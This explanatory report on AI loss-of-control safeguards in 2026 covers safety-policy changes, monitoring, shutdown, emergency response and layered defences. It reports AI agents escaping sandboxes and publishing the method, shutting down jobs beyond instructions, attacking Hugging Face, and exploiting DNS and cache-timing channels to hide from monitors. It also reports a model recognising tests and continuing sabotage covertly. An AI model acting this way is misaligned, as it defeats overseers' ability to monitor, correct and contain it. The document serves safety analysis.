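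### Loosening and tightening in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company relaxing a safety commitment because of competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

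In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, without that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that the old policy required Anthropic to stop training once a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

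People disagree about how firm the original promise was, because it said the system "implicitly" required a pause. Williams and Freund describe it as a commitment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In an online discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety commitments.

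The pledge restricted Anthropic's own training, so dropping it did not directly give any agent more access. The decision still supports the second step of Stix and colleagues' argument, because Anthropic named competition as a reason for relaxing a limit.

Nine months later, Anthropic moved in the other direction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular problem. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

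Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of its plans for the delay, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes should make some escapes harder, but a capable agent might have found many of those weaknesses first.

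Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. Stix and colleagues count AI research among the high-stakes settings for AI, so this is the kind of limit they recommend. But 14 days is short given how quickly Claude's share of the company's research grew during 2026.

The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument, in which a company that holds back always suffers for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and one rise in a volatile price is weak evidence of the long-term effect on the company. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He also called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests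 that a much longer pause would be harder to sustain alone.

Other organisations have tightened limits since the summer. OpenAI is rebuilding its network after the Hugging Face attack, AISI makes staff justify internet access for each test, and California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Each change followed a failure that people noticed, which fits the hopeful view that smaller accidents lead to better limits.

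The loosening of limits is often less visible. Many Claude Code users gradually stop approving actions one at a time, without any company announcing a policy change. Armed forces are relaxing restrictions on where they use autonomous weapons, and the EU has postponed its oversight requirements for high-risk systems. These changes are too different to combine into one measure, and a single year is too short to show whether overall risk is falling.

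Anthropic can end its latest pause as freely as it dropped its earlier pledge. Amodei has called for a law that would require independent testing and let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models they considered too dangerous. The law would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, removing much of the reason the company gave for dropping its pledge in February.

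## Safeguards that remain when the limits are weak or absent

Amodei's proposed law would let regulators stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. Even with such a law, some agents would run with weak limits or none, and others would get past limits that had looked sound. People would then have to rely on the agent's training, on someone noticing the problem and on being able to switch the agent off. Most of these protections make harm less likely or end it sooner, but do not cap how much harm an agent can do.

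### Trained dispositions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, keep to the task and ask before doing anything drastic. These dispositions are part of the model, so they remain when it runs on machines that nobody has restricted. An ordering agent that has learned to question unusual quantities can do so with any supplier, whether or not its payment card has a spending limit.

This safeguard works only if the model behaves in new situations as it did in training and tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model that gives reasons to doubt this. Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model so far and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients up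 more dangerous climbs.

Both of Anthropic's claims can be true. Suppose an old model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and a new one in one task in 20,000. If people give the new model work in which a failure does five times as much harm, the average harm per task is two and a half times as high. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison with a mountain guide because people can choose not to climb a mountain but may be unable to avoid AI once other services depend on it. Their objection is fair as a point about who bears the risk, but it does not change this calculation.

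Early internal versions of Mythos Preview behaved recklessly. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted its method on public websites. In another case, the model was told to end one job and shut down others as well. Nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier versions. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but did not claim that the behaviour had disappeared.

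Tests of such a model are also hard to interpret. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, Mythos Preview showed signs of treating the situation as a possible test. The share was higher in tests of shutdown resistance and highly autonomous work, where a misleading result would matter most.

AISI found that Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research tasks on its own. But when AISI gave it records in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, and in most of those cases covertly. This is worrying for agents that run unattended, because one bad step, or a few lines an attacker has planted in the record, might lead to many more bad steps.

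OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company likewise cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes during research.

### Detection by developers and victims

Monitoring software can check an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes before taking them. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. A monitor can catch only what leaves a trace, so a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't write this down. Models' written reasoning is also tending to become less readable, which leaves monitors with less useful evidence.

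The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

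Victims can sometimes detect what a developer misses, because they can see what happens on their own systems. But they can't be relied on to do so, as the organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's agents show. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It is unclear from this figure how many of them already knew.

Detection also takes time. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that developers should therefore rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Live monitoring would let developers observe the model doing real work. But an alarm may come too late to prevent the action that triggered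 it, and someone still has to decide how serious the alarm is.

### Five warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) offers a scale for making that decision. The institute, an American think tank, borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed warning signs of an attack.

It proposes seven signs of possible loss of control:

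- scheming, or secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from its trained behaviour over time

The warning level depends mainly on where these signs appear and how often. Level 0 is the baseline.

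| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
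| 5 | Controls that no longer work, corrections that have no effect, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

According to the institute, all seven signs had already appeared in both ordinary use and research. That would put the world at Level 2 or higher, though the institute also writes that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that the scale can be difficult to apply. OpenAI's agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But they also took resources without authorisation, disguised some of their commands and broke into a real company's systems, which are features of Level 4. The scale would work better if it rated where the harm occurred separately from where the agent was running.

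A warning level is also of little use unless people have agreed what to do when it rises. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The institute's scale could supply such a threshold if, for instance, developers had to notify the government at Level 3 and suspend the model at Level 4.

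### Withdrawing access: the case of Claude Fable 5

The most direct response to a dangerous agent is to take away something it needs. An administrator can cancel its logins, a hosting company can close its server, and the developer can stop running the model. But they must first identify the right account or machine and have authority over it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

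In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how quickly a developer could withdraw a model. Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to am.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both models, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

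Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

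Anthropic cut off access the same day. Sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. New sessions used either the customer's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the government's reasons, because a demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that on 27 June the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to add software that blocks harmful cybersecurity requests and to give the government access to future models before release. Some harmless coding tasks went to Opus 4.8 while Anthropic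 refined the new software.

One company can therefore switch off a model within hours when it runs every copy or controls access through its partners. This case is weaker evidence about stopping an escaped agent, because the government was worried about people misusing Fable 5, the models did not resist, and Anthropic knew where they were running. Customers also had another model to use, which made the shutdown easier. Officials would have a strong reason to delay if a hospital had no alternative to the model it was about to lose.

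### Preparing for an emergency

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, killing at least dozens of people or causing billions of dollars of damage. This matches the most serious category in China's disaster relief plan. A threshold based on deaths is useful for deciding how much help to send, but responders need an earlier signal to prevent those deaths.

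In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write incident escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They also recommend that governments consider compulsory incident reporting, protect employees who disclose dangers and track large computing resources. Stix and colleagues want broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, as part of keeping the state of vulnerability from leading to harm for as long as it lasts. Much of the necessary work is unfinished, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists incident response and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem among its research priorities.

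Responders also have to work out what is attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American national security officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack before they knew who was responsible. About a week later in the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through the world's computers. Attribution emerged as one of the main needs, because a government that blames another country for an agent's attack might retaliate against the wrong target. Exercises like this can expose questions that a plan should answer, though they cannot show how real officials would perform.

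### RAND's options against a rogue AI

Switching off one data centre would not stop an AI system that had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States might do alone and at short notice against a system that threatened humanity or the survival of the government. His analysis, also for RAND, is preliminary and based on reasoning from published research.

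| Option | Intended effect | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Destroy electronics or the power supplies they need | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
| "Digital vermin" | Use up the computing power that the AI needs | Unintended damage from programs that people may be unable to remove |
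| "Hunter/killer" AI | Find the rogue AI and delete it | Loss of control over the hunter itself |

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would strongly affect roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so hitting a tenth of it would take around 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

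Even then, the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded, but long power lines are exposed. The attack could therefore cripple the grid that people depend on while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a war.

An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could complete it. One approach targets the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.

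Another approach is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States. People could also disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, but disabling the busiest 10 to 20 along with important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some.

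None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it already occupied. People would have to find and delete it without the internet.

Vermeer considers the two software options more likely to work than the others, although neither exists. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto computers and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. A built-in off-switch would make them easier to remove, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A hunter AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, which could make it equally hard to control. Its advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

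Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with software and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. But the options could interfere with each other. A shutdown might stop a hunter from reaching infected machines, and a pulse might destroy the data centres the hunter ran on.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. Advance agreements would also give governments less destructive choices. If several countries had already arranged to isolate networks or cut power to particular data centres, none of them would need to attempt a worldwide shutdown alone.

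### Repairs, backups and alert people

Likely targets can protect themselves without knowing which agent will attack them. They can fix security flaws, keep backups where attackers can't reach them and train staff to question unusual requests. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy for a similar reason.

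A software fix helps only once it reaches users. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the web's software, that could have let an attacker run code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the danger, so the correction had not helped most users. Each organisation still has to install the update.

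Alert people can stop attacks that get past software, as when a maintainer refused malicious code from an AISI test agent. But an agent can approach many people. If each of 50 maintainers independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the agent has about a 92% chance of persuading at least one. Maintainers could lower that chance by warning one another after the first suspicious request.

Defenders also benefit from getting a powerful model before attackers do. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software. This head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix the flaws before similar abilities become widely available.

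### Pauses and unreleased models

A developer can also decide not to release a model, or not to train it at all. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so it may still release the model later.

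The decision is good evidence that a failed alignment test can keep a commercial product off the market. A dangerous model might still pass such a test, particularly if it can recognise when it is being tested.

Withholding a model from the public does not stop the company from running it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so withholding a release would not have prevented the attack. A company can go further by pausing training. Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

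By September, OpenAI had cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model exploited a mistake in the DNS settings to get out on 20 September. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and set teams of agents to look for other weaknesses. The agents found ways out of virtual machines and a hidden method of communicating, in which one agent changed data in a processor's cache and another measured how long the data took to load.

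OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after strengthening the environment. The company announced that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this does not mean that no route exists.

Both of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. Anthropic's six-week delay is due to last until January unless Amodei extends it. Short pauses can be useful if companies use them to make repairs, as OpenAI did, but they do not remove the danger of later models. They also depend on competitors holding back. Critics complained that the suspension of Fable 5 was giving Chinese developers of openly available models time to catch up.

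### Once anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and thieves could leak a private model's weights. Once weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

| Safeguard | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Trained dispositions | They come with the download, but users can retrain the model to weaken them |
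| Detection | The developer cannot monitor private copies, though hosting companies and victims may notice some activity |
| Withdrawal | Companies can cut off copies that use their services, but the developer cannot switch off the model everywhere |
| Emergency response | Authorities can shut down copies they locate, and others can start again elsewhere |
| Repairs, backups and alert people | They still work, against more attackers |
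| Not training or releasing | It is too late for that model, but not for its successors |

Somani and colleagues identify unmonitored use and modification as particular problems with open models. Even a small share of modified copies can matter. If 0.1% of a million downloaded copies lost their trained dispositions, that would be a thousand copies. Resilience is the most lasting safeguard because a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who runs the model, but defenders lose any head start they had.

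### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Because each safeguard has gaps, companies use several at once. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives a sound estimate of the overall risk only if the layers fail independently.

Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous, and its training, a monitor and a sandbox each have a 10% chance of failing to stop it. If those failures are independent, all three fail together $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$ of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all three. If $c$ is the chance of that common cause and $f$ is each layer's failure rate without it, the chance that everything fails is

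$$P = c + (1-c)f^3 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 5.1\%$$

This is about 50 times the first estimate. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 2.6%.

A single cause could plausibly defeat several of an autonomous agent's safeguards at once. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. A model that recognises tests can make its training look sound and lead the developer to monitor it less closely. Safeguards may also run on the same software, as OpenAI's did on its package server. Managers in a hurry to release a product might shorten the tests, widen the agent's access and ignore an alarm. Publishing the weights removes both the developer's monitoring and its off-switch.

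Layers can fail together even without a shared part, because some agents are harder to stop than others. An agent clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be clever enough to deceive a monitor. Suppose nine in ten attempts are clumsy, and each layer misses only 1% of them. The remaining attempts are skilled, and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer then fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together about 7.5% of the time.

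A company may also have fewer working layers of safeguards than its list suggests. OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain. Once the model has wider access in ordinary use, alignment and controls in the surrounding software matter more.

Testing the layers together gives a better estimate than multiplying the results of separate tests. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should not. The results form part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such attacks can uncover common causes of failure that nobody thought to list, but only those that the attacking models can find and do not withhold.
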